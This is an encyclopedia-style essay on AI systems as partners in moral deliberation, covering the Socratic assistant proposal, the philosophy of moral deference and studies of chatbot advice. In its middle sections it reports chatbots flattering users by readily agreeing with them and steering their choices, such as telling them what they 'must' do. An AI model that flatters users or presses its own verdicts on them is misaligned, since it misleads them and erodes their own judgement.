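# AI as a partner in moral deliberation: questioning, checking and advising

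## The idea of a Socratic assistant for moral questions

A Socratic assistant is an AI system that helps a person think through a moral question by asking about their reasons and pointing out faults in them, but leaves the decision to the person. It is named after the Greek philosopher Socrates, who taught mainly by questioning. The philosopher Francisco Lara and the medical ethicist Jan Deckers gave the idea its present shape in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2019), which argued that software could improve people's moral judgement through conversation.

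They propose one kind of artificial moral advisor, a term for any AI system that people build or use to help with moral decisions, including one that simply recommends an answer. Here, "the assistant" means the AI system in such a conversation, whatever role its makers have given it, and "the user" means the person who has the moral question and makes the decision.

### Deliberating about a moral question

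Moral deliberation is the thinking by which a person works out what they ought to do, or may do, by weighing reasons. It often starts from a judgement already half made. Take Dana, who says: "I have no duty to give a kidney to a stranger, because the operation is very risky and nobody must run a serious risk for a stranger." The word "because" marks this as an argument, and it has three steps:

1. Premise: the operation is very risky.
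2. Premise: nobody must run a serious risk for a stranger (that is, nobody is obliged to).
3. Conclusion: Dana has no duty to give a kidney to a stranger.

A premise is a claim from which an argument draws its conclusion. Dana's two premises are different kinds of claim. Hospital records can help show how risky the operation is, but they couldn't settle what people owe to strangers.

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. "All fish can fly; a trout is a fish; so a trout can fly" is valid but unsound, because the first premise is false. If one of Dana's premises turned out to be false, her argument would be unsound too, but she might still be right, for some other reason, that she has no duty to give a kidney.

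### Socrates as midwife

Socrates left no writings, and we know his way of questioning mostly from the dialogues of his pupil Plato. In the early dialogues, Socrates professes ignorance, asks someone to define a virtue, and then gives counterexamples to the definition. In the *Laches*, a general defines courage as standing one's ground in battle, and Socrates brings up soldiers who fight bravely while retreating. The people he questions often turn hostile. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, attributes this partly to Socrates claiming ignorance while sometimes arguing from a doctrine of his own.

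The *Theaetetus* gives a gentler picture, in which Socrates compares himself to a midwife, as his mother was. He says he has no wisdom of his own, but he can help others bring forth their ideas, which he then tests and refutes if they aren't worth keeping. Lara expects users to accept questioning more readily from this figure, who has no ideas to plant in their minds, but admits that many will still find it unpleasant to give up their beliefs.

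Lara and Deckers keep the form of the Socratic exchange. The user always answers first, the assistant scrutinises that answer in stages, and the user has the last word. They drop Plato's theory that questioning revives knowledge the soul acquired in earlier lives, along with the search for definitions of the virtues. The user ends up with a moral judgement of their own that has stood up to tests of fact, logic and ethics. Lara later also dropped Socrates' assumption that the questioning leads to an objective, universal truth.

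Lara and Deckers want the assistant to be free of any built-in ethical theory, but they also want it to press users to be consistent. Elsewhere in the same paper, while arguing that computers cannot be moral agents, they insist that a person who denies the goodness of consistency makes no logical error. By that standard, a demand for consistency is already a value. Lara more or less accepts this, calling the assistant neutral about substantive values (what matters and which acts are right) but openly committed to procedural ones (how to reason well).

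### Decide, advise or question

Lara and Deckers came to the Socratic design by rejecting two others, which they call exhaustive and auxiliary enhancement.

In exhaustive enhancement, designers build a conception of morality into a machine, which then works out what people should do. People comply either because something like a brain implant directs their actions or because a machine or a political system penalises disobedience. Such a system would decide whether Dana should give the kidney, regardless of her reasons. Lara and Deckers object, among other things, that there is no agreement on which moral theory to build in and that people would stop exercising moral judgement altogether.

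In auxiliary enhancement, the machine gives advice based on values the user has already chosen. Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed a version in 2015 in which the user ranks values from a list and the system recommends whatever fits the ranking. Two years later, Alberto Giubilini and Savulescu suggested that users might choose between ready-made versions, including one designed by Catholic experts for people who want to live as good Catholics. Users of either system can refuse its advice, but Lara and Deckers still find them too passive. If Dana had ranked her own safety above the needs of strangers, she could take the recommendation without understanding how it followed from her ranking, and she would never be asked why she put safety first. Savulescu and Maslen conceded that their system might encourage people to defer to it when they should be reflecting.

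In Socratic enhancement, Dana puts forward her argument and the assistant questions it. She doesn't start by giving it a list of her values, and those values may change as they talk. Lara and Deckers care more about whether she gets better at reasoning than about which answer she reaches, so that she would still reason well if the machine stopped working.

### The six functions

Lara and Deckers give the assistant six functions. They also supply short questions, and most of the sample questions here are adapted from theirs.

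| Function | What the assistant does | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical support | Flags factual claims that the evidence contradicts | Do you know that this claim has no scientific basis? |
| Conceptual clarity | Points out words with more than one meaning | What do you mean by this word? |
| Argumentative logic | Shows where a conclusion does not follow or two judgements clash | Do you see that these two statements contradict each other? |
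| Ethical plausibility | Compares the judgement with ethical theories, common opinion and the law | Do you know that few people share this value? |
| Personal limitations | Warns of tiredness, hunger, noise and other conditions that can spoil judgement | Is this a good moment for an important decision? |
| Carrying out the decision | Suggests how to act on the judgement the user has reached | Would this be the best way to do it in your circumstances? |

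Some of the assistant's questions don't belong to any single function. It can ask "Why?", ask it again, and then ask whether the user has given their last reason.

Many of the other questions imply a judgement by the assistant. Asking Dana whether she realises that two of her statements conflict tells her that they do, so the assistant must already have assessed her reasoning. Lara says that his version of the system, SocrAI, judges for itself whether a user's answers meet the standards of fact, clarity and logic. It withholds a verdict only on the moral question. An assistant that misjudged the facts or the logic could therefore mislead a user badly without saying what is right or wrong.

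In 2021, Lara added a function he calls cognitive empathy, the ability to work out how another person thinks and feels without necessarily sharing the feeling or wanting to help. He imagined using virtual reality to put the user in someone else's position. For Dana, that might be the position of a patient waiting for a kidney. Lara chose this form of empathy because an assistant that tried to make users more compassionate would be promoting a substantive value.

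### Programs before 2019

Software for moral problems predates the Socratic proposal, and Lara and Deckers review much of it. Several programs applied a fixed method to each case. Truth-Teller compared concrete dilemmas, and SIROCCO dealt with engineering ethics. MedEthEx, an advisor for medical ethics, drew on W. D. Ross's theory that people have several basic duties, any of which can give way to a weightier one. It combined this with John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together.

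Lara and Deckers see their Socratic assistant as closer to a group of teaching programs. One of these used the real case of Dax Cowart, a man with severe, very painful burns who insisted on his right to stop the treatment others had imposed on him. Students watched interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer, his mother and the staff who cared for him. Every so often the program asked them to decide whether to grant his request to be allowed to die, then showed them material that might make them reconsider.

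The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University took a different approach with an app for ethical decisions. The user judges how an option would affect everyone with a stake in it, using five criteria: utility, rights, justice, the common good and virtue. The user then ranks the criteria by importance to the case, and the app turns the answers into a score and advises whether to change the option. In 2011 Helen Seville and Debora Field outlined another tool, an Ethical Decision Assistant that anyone could use on the web. It would lead people to reconsider their values in light of consequences and consistency, without giving them answers. This is close to the Socratic idea, though Lara and Deckers think it leaves no room for real interaction between person and machine.

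None of these could have read Dana's argument in her own words and replied to it. The Cowart program contained one case and a stock of recorded interviews. The Markkula app lets users enter any option, but it works from ratings, so it can't use a premise such as "nobody must run a serious risk for a stranger."

### What large language models changed

The system that Lara and Deckers imagined in 2019 would draw on databases about science, linguistics, logic and the ways people reason morally, and on the conclusions of experts in ethics and argumentation. Sensors would monitor the user's body and surroundings. A voice assistant would use all this information to question the user. Two years later Lara looked to IBM's Project Debater, which assembled arguments from large collections of documents, and to GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Large language models, the basis of today's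 chatbots, are AI systems trained on text to produce and respond to language. Lara thought both systems would need a lot of adaptation because he saw them as tools for arguing persuasively. He also thought conversation with virtual assistants was slow and sometimes ineffective, and that human teachers were better at it.

That disadvantage did not last. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and within weeks the philosopher Jon Rueda observed, in an interview for Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* (2023), that people now felt they were having a real conversation with an AI system. He said nobody had yet developed the Socratic assistant commercially, although some companies had approached Lara about it.

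By 2026 an off-the-shelf chatbot could manage the conversation with very little preparation, and without sensors or a specially built database of expert opinion. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some participants first talked the decision over with ChatGPT-5.5. In three short paragraphs of instructions, the researchers described the lottery and asked the model to stay on the subject. The chats lasted about four minutes on average, and the model wrote about 525 words in each.

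But a chatbot can hold the conversation without being Socratic. In 64% of those chats, the model suggested a sum to donate. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with a chatbot, describes a more extreme pattern. Users kept asking whether they were doing the right thing about spending, dating, careers and much else, and the chatbot told them what they "should" and "must" do. Many adopted its language and rules.

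A chatbot of this sort does not fit neatly into the 2019 division. It does not decide in the exhaustive sense, because users are free to ignore its recommendations, and it does not work from values that they have listed and ranked. Its recommendations follow whatever tendencies its training and instructions have given it. The same underlying model might also act as a Socratic assistant if its instructions told it to question and to withhold a verdict, whereas in 2019 that role would have taken a separate machine.

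### How many people ask

Surveys and usage studies show that many people bring personal decisions to chatbots. They contain much less evidence on moral questions, partly because few researchers count them separately.

The largest count comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health, careers, relationships and money accounted for 76% of that group. Ethics was a separate category, but it shared the remaining 24% with law, parenting, spirituality and personal development, so explicitly ethical questions made up at most about 1.4% of all conversations. The true figure for moral questions is probably higher, because Anthropic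 filed each conversation under its most prominent topic. Dana's question about her kidney, for example, could easily have been filed under health.

OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT is lower still, though it defined the category more narrowly. Its 2025 study classified 1.9% of conversations as personal reflection or advice on relationships and feelings, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*.

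The share of people who use chatbots for personal matters is much higher than the share of conversations about such matters, because someone who asks a chatbot for code every day may ask it about their marriage only twice a year. In a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University, 27% of American adults who use the internet had used a chatbot for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of that group, 53% (about 14% of adult internet users) agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, and 26% (about 7%) had used it to explore their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs. The Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults a narrower question in February and found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support, including one in five of those under 30.

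Frequent chatbot users ask for personal advice far more often. Of the 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% consulted a chatbot about personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and only 12% never did. But 87% used chatbots for some purpose at least a few times a week, so the participants do not represent the public.

The psychologist David DeSteno wrote in a 2026 Washington Post column, *People of faith are finding a new moral guide in AI*, that millions of people now seek moral guidance from chatbots. He also described studies, led by his collaborators Helen Zheng and Liane Young, in which the more religious people were, the more often they asked chatbots for such guidance. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how readily each person sought moral advice from any source.

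## Whether to take a machine's word on a moral question

A person who asks a chatbot what they ought to do may get a verdict, and then has to decide how much weight to give it. The dispute over that weight is partly about machines, but philosophers were arguing before computers existed about whether an adult should settle a moral question on anyone else's word.

### The case for asking

The case for machine advice begins with people's failings. Lara and Deckers point out that lying, corruption, racism and murder have survived religion, education and every other traditional attempt to make people better. They blame this partly on biology, which they think limits how well we reason and how much we care about others. Much of this behaviour also violates people's own standards. Someone who sincerely believes in fairness may still make excuses for a friend that they wouldn't accept from a stranger.

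A machine has no friends whose wrongdoing it might excuse. Supporters of moral machines also expect them to be consistent and to work out what is right without tiring. Dana's own body is at stake in her question, so she has reason to want an opinion from a person or machine with nothing to lose.

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth described an ideal observer who knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them at once, has no personal interest or passion in the matter, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Giubilini and Savulescu modelled their artificial moral advisor on this observer, though theirs would work from the user's own values. Today's chatbots resemble Firth's observer in some ways. Their training text covers more medicine, law and moral philosophy than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they will discuss the same worry repeatedly, at any hour. *In God We Trust,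 In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) adds that these conversations are often private and free of judgement.

It is harder to accept that a chatbot is disinterested. It has no personal stake in whether someone donates a kidney, but a company trained it partly on people's ratings of its answers, which can make it too ready to agree with the user.

### Five objections to letting machines decide

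Lara and Deckers raised five objections to exhaustive enhancement, in which a machine decides and people comply. Some of these objections are weaker against a chatbot that gives advice, because users can ignore the advice and machines have changed a great deal since 2019.

One objection is that designers would have to build in a moral theory when people don't agree on which. Lara and Deckers think that offering a choice of machines, say one utilitarian and one based on duties, would make matters worse, because people who obeyed different machines could never reach agreement. They also considered having a machine copy ordinary people's judgements, but a project at MIT had asked more than two million people around the world what a driverless car should do in a dilemma, and the answers varied significantly between cultures. Experts disagree as well. MedEthEx learned from the judgements of a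 medical ethicist, and *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) notes that it could not learn from two who disagreed. A large language model can learn from millions of people who disagree, and nobody has to choose a theory for it first. But the objection holds whatever the technology, because any machine that recommends one option over another favours some people's moral views, and those who disagree can ask why they should accept its recommendation.

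Lara and Deckers also worried about error, specifically programming mistakes and accidents such as a short circuit. One reply is that people make mistakes too, but that defends an adviser, whose mistakes a user can catch, better than a machine that everyone has to obey. The typical mistakes have also changed. An engineer could trace a bad recommendation from an older program to a rule or a training case, but nobody can reliably do that with a large language model, which may also answer the same question differently on different days. Krügel and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, found that an early ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes argued against it.

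The objection that machines are not moral agents relied most on what computers could do in 2019. Lara and Deckers imagine a man called Geoff, who has always eaten mussels and finds unknown animals on a beach that look just like them. If the animals spoke to him as he was about to boil them, he might be moved to stop. Lara and Deckers argue that a computer would advise him to treat them as mussels, because it works from features that its designers specified in advance. A current chatbot given this story would almost certainly tell Geoff to treat talking animals differently from mussels, although nobody had programmed it with a rule about them.

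Improving chatbots does not resolve the rest of the objection. Lara and Deckers hold that moral judgement requires emotional sensitivity, and they doubt that anything people build from molecules could have it. Even if they are right, this counts more against a machine that decides than against one that advises. An adviser that felt nothing could still mention a consideration Dana had missed, and she could then judge for herself whether it mattered.

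They also feared that a machine would keep moral views from changing. If people in the nineteenth century had handed their decisions to one, it might have preserved their views on slavery and the role of women. Lara and Deckers take up John Stuart Mill's idea that moral progress needs dissent. But companies now replace their models every few months, and the models' moral leanings can change in the process. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. Nobody had argued for the change, so it is hard to call it progress. The same paper raises the possibility of a loop in which a model picks up its users' leanings and feeds them back. With a few chatbots advising hundreds of millions of people, dissent could dwindle even if the models kept changing.

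The last objection, which Lara and Deckers put as a dilemma, is that morality itself would disappear. If people cannot tell right from wrong, they could obey the machine only out of blind faith. If some of them can, handing over their decisions may weaken that ability. If a brain implant directed people's actions, nobody would be making moral decisions at all. The objection becomes more pressing as the technology improves, because people are more tempted to hand over decisions to a better machine. But it assumes that they hand over the whole decision, which a user who weighs the machine's advice has not done.

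### What is odd about moral deference

Moral deference means adopting a moral view because someone else holds it, without grasping the reasons for it. The philosopher Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has realized that eating it raises moral issues. Rather than think about them, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

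Many philosophers find this troubling, though they wouldn't object to Eleanor trusting the same friend on whether animals can suffer. *A plea for moral deference* records that they have called moral deference "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy".

In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) accepts that Eleanor may gain knowledge but argues that she lacks moral understanding, which consists of a set of abilities. A person who understands why something is wrong can follow an explanation of it and give one in their own words. They can also work out from the reasons that it is wrong, supply the reasons if told that it is wrong, and do both in similar cases. If a chatbot gave Dana a correct verdict on her kidney without giving reasons, she would still not know whether the same verdict applied to donating bone marrow, or to giving a kidney to a cousin she had never met.

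Understanding also affects an action's moral worth. Hills adapts Kant's example of a shopkeeper who gives customers the right change. If he does so only because someone told him it is right, he does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right, so his action lacks moral worth. Hills thinks a virtuous person responds to those reasons directly. Such a person can still seek advice, because talking a problem through and assessing what others say both exercise understanding. She even thinks that some people with poor judgement would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do.

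In *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009), Sarah McGrath considers what follows from moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. We defer to experts about science and geography because they are better placed than we are to discover the facts. If there are moral facts, some of them far from obvious, then some people ought to be better at discovering those too, and deferring to them should seem just as ordinary. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* proposes that moral deference looks suspicious when the other person is no better placed to know than we are. On that explanation, it could be reasonable to defer to a real moral expert if we could find one.

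Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, denies that there is any general problem with taking someone's word on a moral question. For example, a couple planning a wedding ask a friend whose judgement they trust whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. Nobody finds this disturbing. The couple have good reason to ask, because they may be biased by having to pay any shortfall themselves. The friend may also be better at recognising unfairness, a skill that Sliwa compares to reading X-rays because it improves with practice. She argues that the troubling cases disturb us for reasons other than deference. When a man phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his expensive suit to save a drowning child, we are disturbed that he needs to ask.

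David Enoch's *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) bases its case for deference on the risk to other people. Suppose you know that an adviser is more likely than you are to be right, and that a mistake would wrong somebody else. If you insist on making up your own mind, you expose that person to a greater risk for the sake of your own moral achievement. Enoch agrees that someone who defers misses out on something valuable, but thinks they should often defer anyway. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) similarly argues against Hills that even if relying on someone's word is less than ideal, it does not follow that we would do better to ignore it.

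Hills and her critics disagree less than it first appears. Hills accepts advice that people assess for themselves, while Sliwa and Enoch defend deferring to an adviser whom one has good reason to think reliable. A chatbot can easily give people reasons to assess, but establishing that it is reliable is much harder.

### An adviser whose record nobody can check

A doctor who asks a colleague to read an X-ray can often find out later which of them was right. We can rarely check answers to moral questions this way. Hills notes that there are no accredited moral experts, and that widespread disagreement should lower our confidence in anyone who claims to be one. She adds that we only need somebody with the experience and judgement to be right about the question at hand, not somebody who is always right.

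If Dana asked a friend, she could consider how the friend treats people, what they have lived through and how their earlier advice looks in hindsight. A chatbot has no conduct of this kind to examine, and the model she consults this year may not be the one she consulted last year. A model trained on other people's accounts would also seem to lack first-hand experience, which Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), argues is important for achieving moral understanding.

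Researchers can test a model on moral cases where nearly everyone agrees. A model that failed would be a poor adviser, but passing is weaker evidence than it seems, because people mostly seek advice on contested questions. Whether anyone can be a moral expert is also disputed. The philosophers Blanca Rodríguez-López and Jon Rueda have argued that machines could have moral expertise. *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026) replies that their claim needs to be tested against theories of how anyone comes to know moral truths.

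Sliwa's point about bias suggests that a machine could usefully advise the wedding couple without being wiser than they are, provided it doesn't share their interest in saving money. It must also have no other bias that favors the same answer. A chatbot inclined to agree with its users would pick up the couple's bias from them, even though it has no money at stake.

Reasons are easier to trust than verdicts. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, observe that we can accept a good reason even from a person we think is lying, because we judge the reason for ourselves. If a chatbot offers Dana a comparison with other risks that people take for strangers, she can consider whether the comparison is fair without knowing the chatbot's record, though she would still have to check any medical facts in it. The Socratic design asks users to judge reasons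 in roughly this way, which avoids much of the trouble with deference as long as people do weigh the reasons.

### Losing the skill, keeping the responsibility

In a 2015 article, the philosopher Shannon Vallor named the feared loss of ability "moral deskilling". When machines took over the work of many craftsmen, their skills died out for lack of practice, and Vallor argues that the same could happen to moral judgement. She follows Aristotle in holding that people learn to judge well by practising in many different situations, so a technology that removes those occasions can stop the skill from forming. Lara and Deckers, drawing on Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, add that Aristotle thought moral understanding developed through practice was part of a good life, so people who lost it would be worse off even if the machine always chose correctly.

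But asking for advice can also be a form of practice. Sliwa's trainee doctor learns to read X-rays partly by asking a supervisor about the difficult ones, and Vallor herself allows that technology could improve moral skills as well as erode them. The trainee, though, looks at the X-ray before asking and will one day have to read them alone. Someone who consults a chatbot before forming any view, and expects always to have one at hand, learns much less from the exchange. Vallor argues that people's moral reasoning could get worse, but whether it does is a question for experiments.

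Advice also raises the question of who is to blame when it goes wrong. In *Blame It on the AI?* (2022), Mihaela Constantinescu and colleagues draw on Aristotle and recent philosophy to set out four conditions for moral responsibility, and conclude that artificial moral advisors do not meet them, so users can't shift their responsibility onto the machine. Constantinescu and colleagues think a good advisor may even increase users' responsibility, because it can tell them more about their situation, leaving them less able to plead ignorance.

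This seems right about a user who asks for information and then decides. If Dana learned from a chatbot about a risk to someone else and ignored it, she could hardly say afterwards that she hadn't known. It is less convincing when the advice influenced the user without their noticing, or when the user couldn't have told that it was bad. The company that trained the model knows far more about its tendencies than any user does, and it chose to offer the model to people who would ask it for advice. The company is therefore still responsible for the advice, even when the user is responsible for the decision.

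### Comparisons with an ethicist

Several experiments have compared models' moral advice with advice from people. Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, showed each of 404 participants one of 50 questions from ten advice columns, with a columnist's answer and ChatGPT's. Participants found ChatGPT's advice more balanced, complete and empathetic. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 American adults to rate explanations of why various acts were right or wrong, without telling them the source of each one. They rated GPT-4's explanations higher than those written by university students.

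The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist column in the New York Times, is a much more demanding comparison. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) had 900 people rate advice from Appiah and OpenAI's GPT-4o on 50 dilemmas from the column. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, participants rated the model's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, but there was no significant difference in nuance.

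Those raters were members of the public, who might miss subtle flaws. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) therefore recruited three groups: 100 people online, 69 MBA students at the Wharton School, and a panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, 17 of whom responded. The researchers chose 20 of Appiah's columns published after GPT-4's release, so that his replies could not have been in its training data. They also gave the model one of his replies as an example of style.

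Some participants rated single replies for usefulness without knowing the source, and their ratings of Appiah and GPT-4 did not differ significantly. Others saw both replies and chose GPT-4's as more useful 57% of the time. Online participants chose it 59.6% of the time, experts 55.5% and MBA students 51.3%, but only the online result differed significantly from an even split. Only 11 experts made this comparison, so experts in general could clearly prefer either source.

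The main experiment tested whether people would accept such advice from a machine. Meincke and colleagues divided 642 online participants into three groups.

| What participants saw | What they chose between | Share choosing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma alone | Advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT | 27.4% |
| The dilemma and both replies, with the sources named | Which reply was more useful | 46.8% |
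| The dilemma and both replies, with the sources hidden | Which reply was more useful | 53.7% |

Naming the source lowered the AI's figure by about seven percentage points. The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% is harder to interpret because both the question and the information changed. People may prefer to consult a person and still think a machine wrote the more useful paragraph. In four of the dilemmas, the AI did worse after people had read its advice. These were less emotional questions, such as whether to move unattended gear on a beach, and Appiah had given clear instructions, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

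GPT-4 dates from 2023 and today's models are far more capable, so a new comparison might favour the AI more strongly, but it would still measure what people think of the advice. The researchers had no correct answers to mark the replies against in any of these studies, and matching Appiah proves moral expertise only if Appiah's own answers are right.

Readers' opinions of advice also depend on things other than whether it is right. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah did. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, argues that such wording explains the high ratings in their experiment. Imitating Appiah's style reduces the problem, but Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants still judged substance and writing together.

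The conclusion of a piece of advice can also affect how people rate it. In an experiment by Landes and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote advice for both sides of some everyday dilemmas. Participants who read the unselfish advice rated its quality 79 out of 100 on average, while those who read the selfish advice rated it 39. The unselfish advice may have been better. But if readers rate advice partly by whether they like its conclusion, a model can get high ratings by endorsing what most people already believe.

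### What makes people follow the advice

Landes and colleagues then tested whether people follow moral advice because of the reasons in it. They used small, familiar dilemmas, such as one in which someone has promised to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer online who will pay $300.

In the first of three studies, researchers gave 189 people in the UK advice written by GPT-4o and attributed it either to ChatGPT or to Frederick Shields, a fictional doctor of philosophy. Participants rated Shields as more reliable, but his advice changed their answers no more than ChatGPT's did. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 6,896 people in 12 countries, who generally trusted human advisors more but still tended to shift towards the AI's advice.

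In the second study, 490 people first chatted with a model called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to give half of them useless advice. When one participant asked about teammates not doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Everyone then read a sensible-looking passage about a moral dilemma, supposedly from the same model. Those who had seen the absurd advice trusted AdviceAI much less, but the passage changed their answers as much as it changed the other participants' answers.

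The third study, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for the advice. AdviceAI recommended the selfish option and added plausible reasons, a mere restatement of the dilemma, or nonsense about laptops becoming sentient. With only the restatement, the recommendation moved people about seven points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale, and plausible reasons made no significant difference. The nonsense moved people about seven points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if nothing looks wrong, defer to it.

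Krügel and colleagues (2026), in *Justification optional*, found a similar result when they gave 1,269 people a life-and-death dilemma. Participants accepted advice no more readily when it came with reasons, whether they believed it was from a chatbot or a human moral advisor. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people may welcome advice as a way out of a dilemma. If so, people may be passing the responsibility to someone or something else, which Constantinescu and colleagues say they cannot properly do.

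These findings are awkward for both sides of the debate on deference. Participants did not rely on reasons, which Hills would want them to do, or consider the adviser's record, which Sliwa's and Enoch's arguments require. People seem to treat human advisers the same way, so the fault may lie in how they take advice generally. But nobody in these experiments had to live with the outcome, and Dana would probably read advice about her own kidney more carefully than advice about a stranger's laptop.

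Zheng and colleagues, whose work DeSteno described in his column, studied who turns to chatbots for moral advice. In two 2025 studies, they asked 695 Americans how often they prayed and attended services, how often they sought moral advice from a chatbot, and whether they regarded chatbots as trusted authorities on morality. Religious activity correlated moderately with seeking such advice (0.31 and 0.33).

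The main explanation was that religious people ask for moral advice more often in general. The paper only partly supports DeSteno's statement that the difference remained after allowing for this. When Zheng and colleagues controlled for how often participants consulted other, non-religious sources, the link with religious activity was weaker but remained in the second study, and was no longer significant in the first.

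People who saw chatbots as moral authorities also asked them for advice more often, and this view helped to explain the link with religion in both studies. The evidence that religious people are more inclined to see chatbots this way is weaker, because in the second study the difference was no longer significant after Zheng and colleagues controlled for age, education, income, social status and politics. A general respect for authority also explained little once they considered it alongside the other factors. Because they surveyed people at a single point in time, they can't tell whether religious practice causes anyone to consult a chatbot. They also asked only about seeking advice, which people may then reject.

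People may value an adviser that disagrees with them, as long as its reasons fit their values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* describes an experiment in which participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read advice from three chatbots on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare for a presentation. The researchers used the questionnaire to work out which option each participant's values favoured. One chatbot recommended that option for reasons that fitted the person's values, another recommended it for reasons that didn't, and the third appealed to the person's values but recommended the other option.

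Asked which chatbot they would rather consult, participants picked the third 40% of the time, more often than either of the others. That preference weakened when they considered using the chatbots for new tasks. The chatbot that matched both their values and the favoured option became more popular, but none of the three was consistently preferred. Participants were also warier of giving a chatbot a larger role. They declined all three in 12% of cases when the chatbot would only be consulted, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf.

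The 40% figure needs a caveat because the researchers inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire rather than from participants' own decisions. Someone who values friendship above achievement might still have meant to skip the party, and a chatbot counted as disagreeing with that person would actually have agreed with them.

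## Choosing what the assistant does

Anyone who builds an assistant, or writes instructions for a chatbot, has to decide what job to give it. Lara and Deckers sorted the possibilities into deciding, advising and questioning. But "advising" covers several different jobs, and some later proposals fit none of the three categories. The main designs differ in what the user has to do and what they get back.

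| Role | What the user supplies | What the assistant returns |
|---|---|---|
| Values adviser | A ranking of values from a list | The option that best fits the ranking |
| Ideal observer | Moral principles, or a choice of ready-made version | Options in order of how well they fit the principles |
| Digital twin | Their own writings and other personal records | Advice in line with their changing values, with reasons |
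| Panel of mentors | A question, and replies to each mentor | Views from several moral traditions |
| Opponent | A position and the values behind it | A sustained case for the other side |
| Questioner | A tentative answer and the reasons for it | Questions and objections, with no moral verdict |

### Advice from the user's own values

In *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, Savulescu and Maslen (2015) have each user rank their own values so that the values adviser can work even though people disagree about what is right. They argue that the adviser would also make people more autonomous by helping them overcome psychological limitations that stop them from acting on those values.

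The advice can be no better than the ranking. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, Klincewicz (2016) objects that such a system is too weak to guide anyone's behaviour. A user who starts with bad values would just apply them more consistently. He proposes a machine that tries to persuade people with arguments from moral theories such as Kantianism and utilitarianism.

Volkman and Gabriels (2023) describe a dilemma in *AI Moral Enhancement*. An adviser that only applies the user's values respects the variety of moral views, but it can't improve anyone very much. An adviser that pushes a particular ethical view could do more, but users who don't share that view would have to either obey it or carry on as before, and obeying would amount to letting the machine decide. Klincewicz has a partial answer, since a person convinced by an argument is not simply obeying, but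 someone would still have to choose his machine's theories.

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) begin *The Artificial Moral Advisor* with everyday failures. For example, someone who cares about the environment wants to recycle a cup but chooses the wrong bin because they don't know what the cup is made of or where the contents of each bin end up. Their proposed AI adviser would gather such facts, apply the user's principles and rank the options. If the user had no clear principles, it could ask about particular cases and work out rules from the answers. It could also take a partner's values into account when choosing a restaurant for two.

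Unlike Firth's ideal observer, this adviser would give only conditional advice, of the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this." If Dana entered "nobody must run a serious risk for a stranger" as a principle, the adviser would apply it without checking whether it was true.

A personal adviser would also apply a psychopath's principles as efficiently as a saint's. Giubilini and Savulescu therefore want a panel of moral experts to set basic filters, which might stop the adviser from ever recommending killing or stealing. They accept that the filters would make the adviser unreliable in the rare cases where stealing is right, such as to save someone from starvation, but think this is tolerable if users know about it. The filters bring back some of the disagreement that a personal adviser was supposed to avoid, because somebody has to choose the experts.

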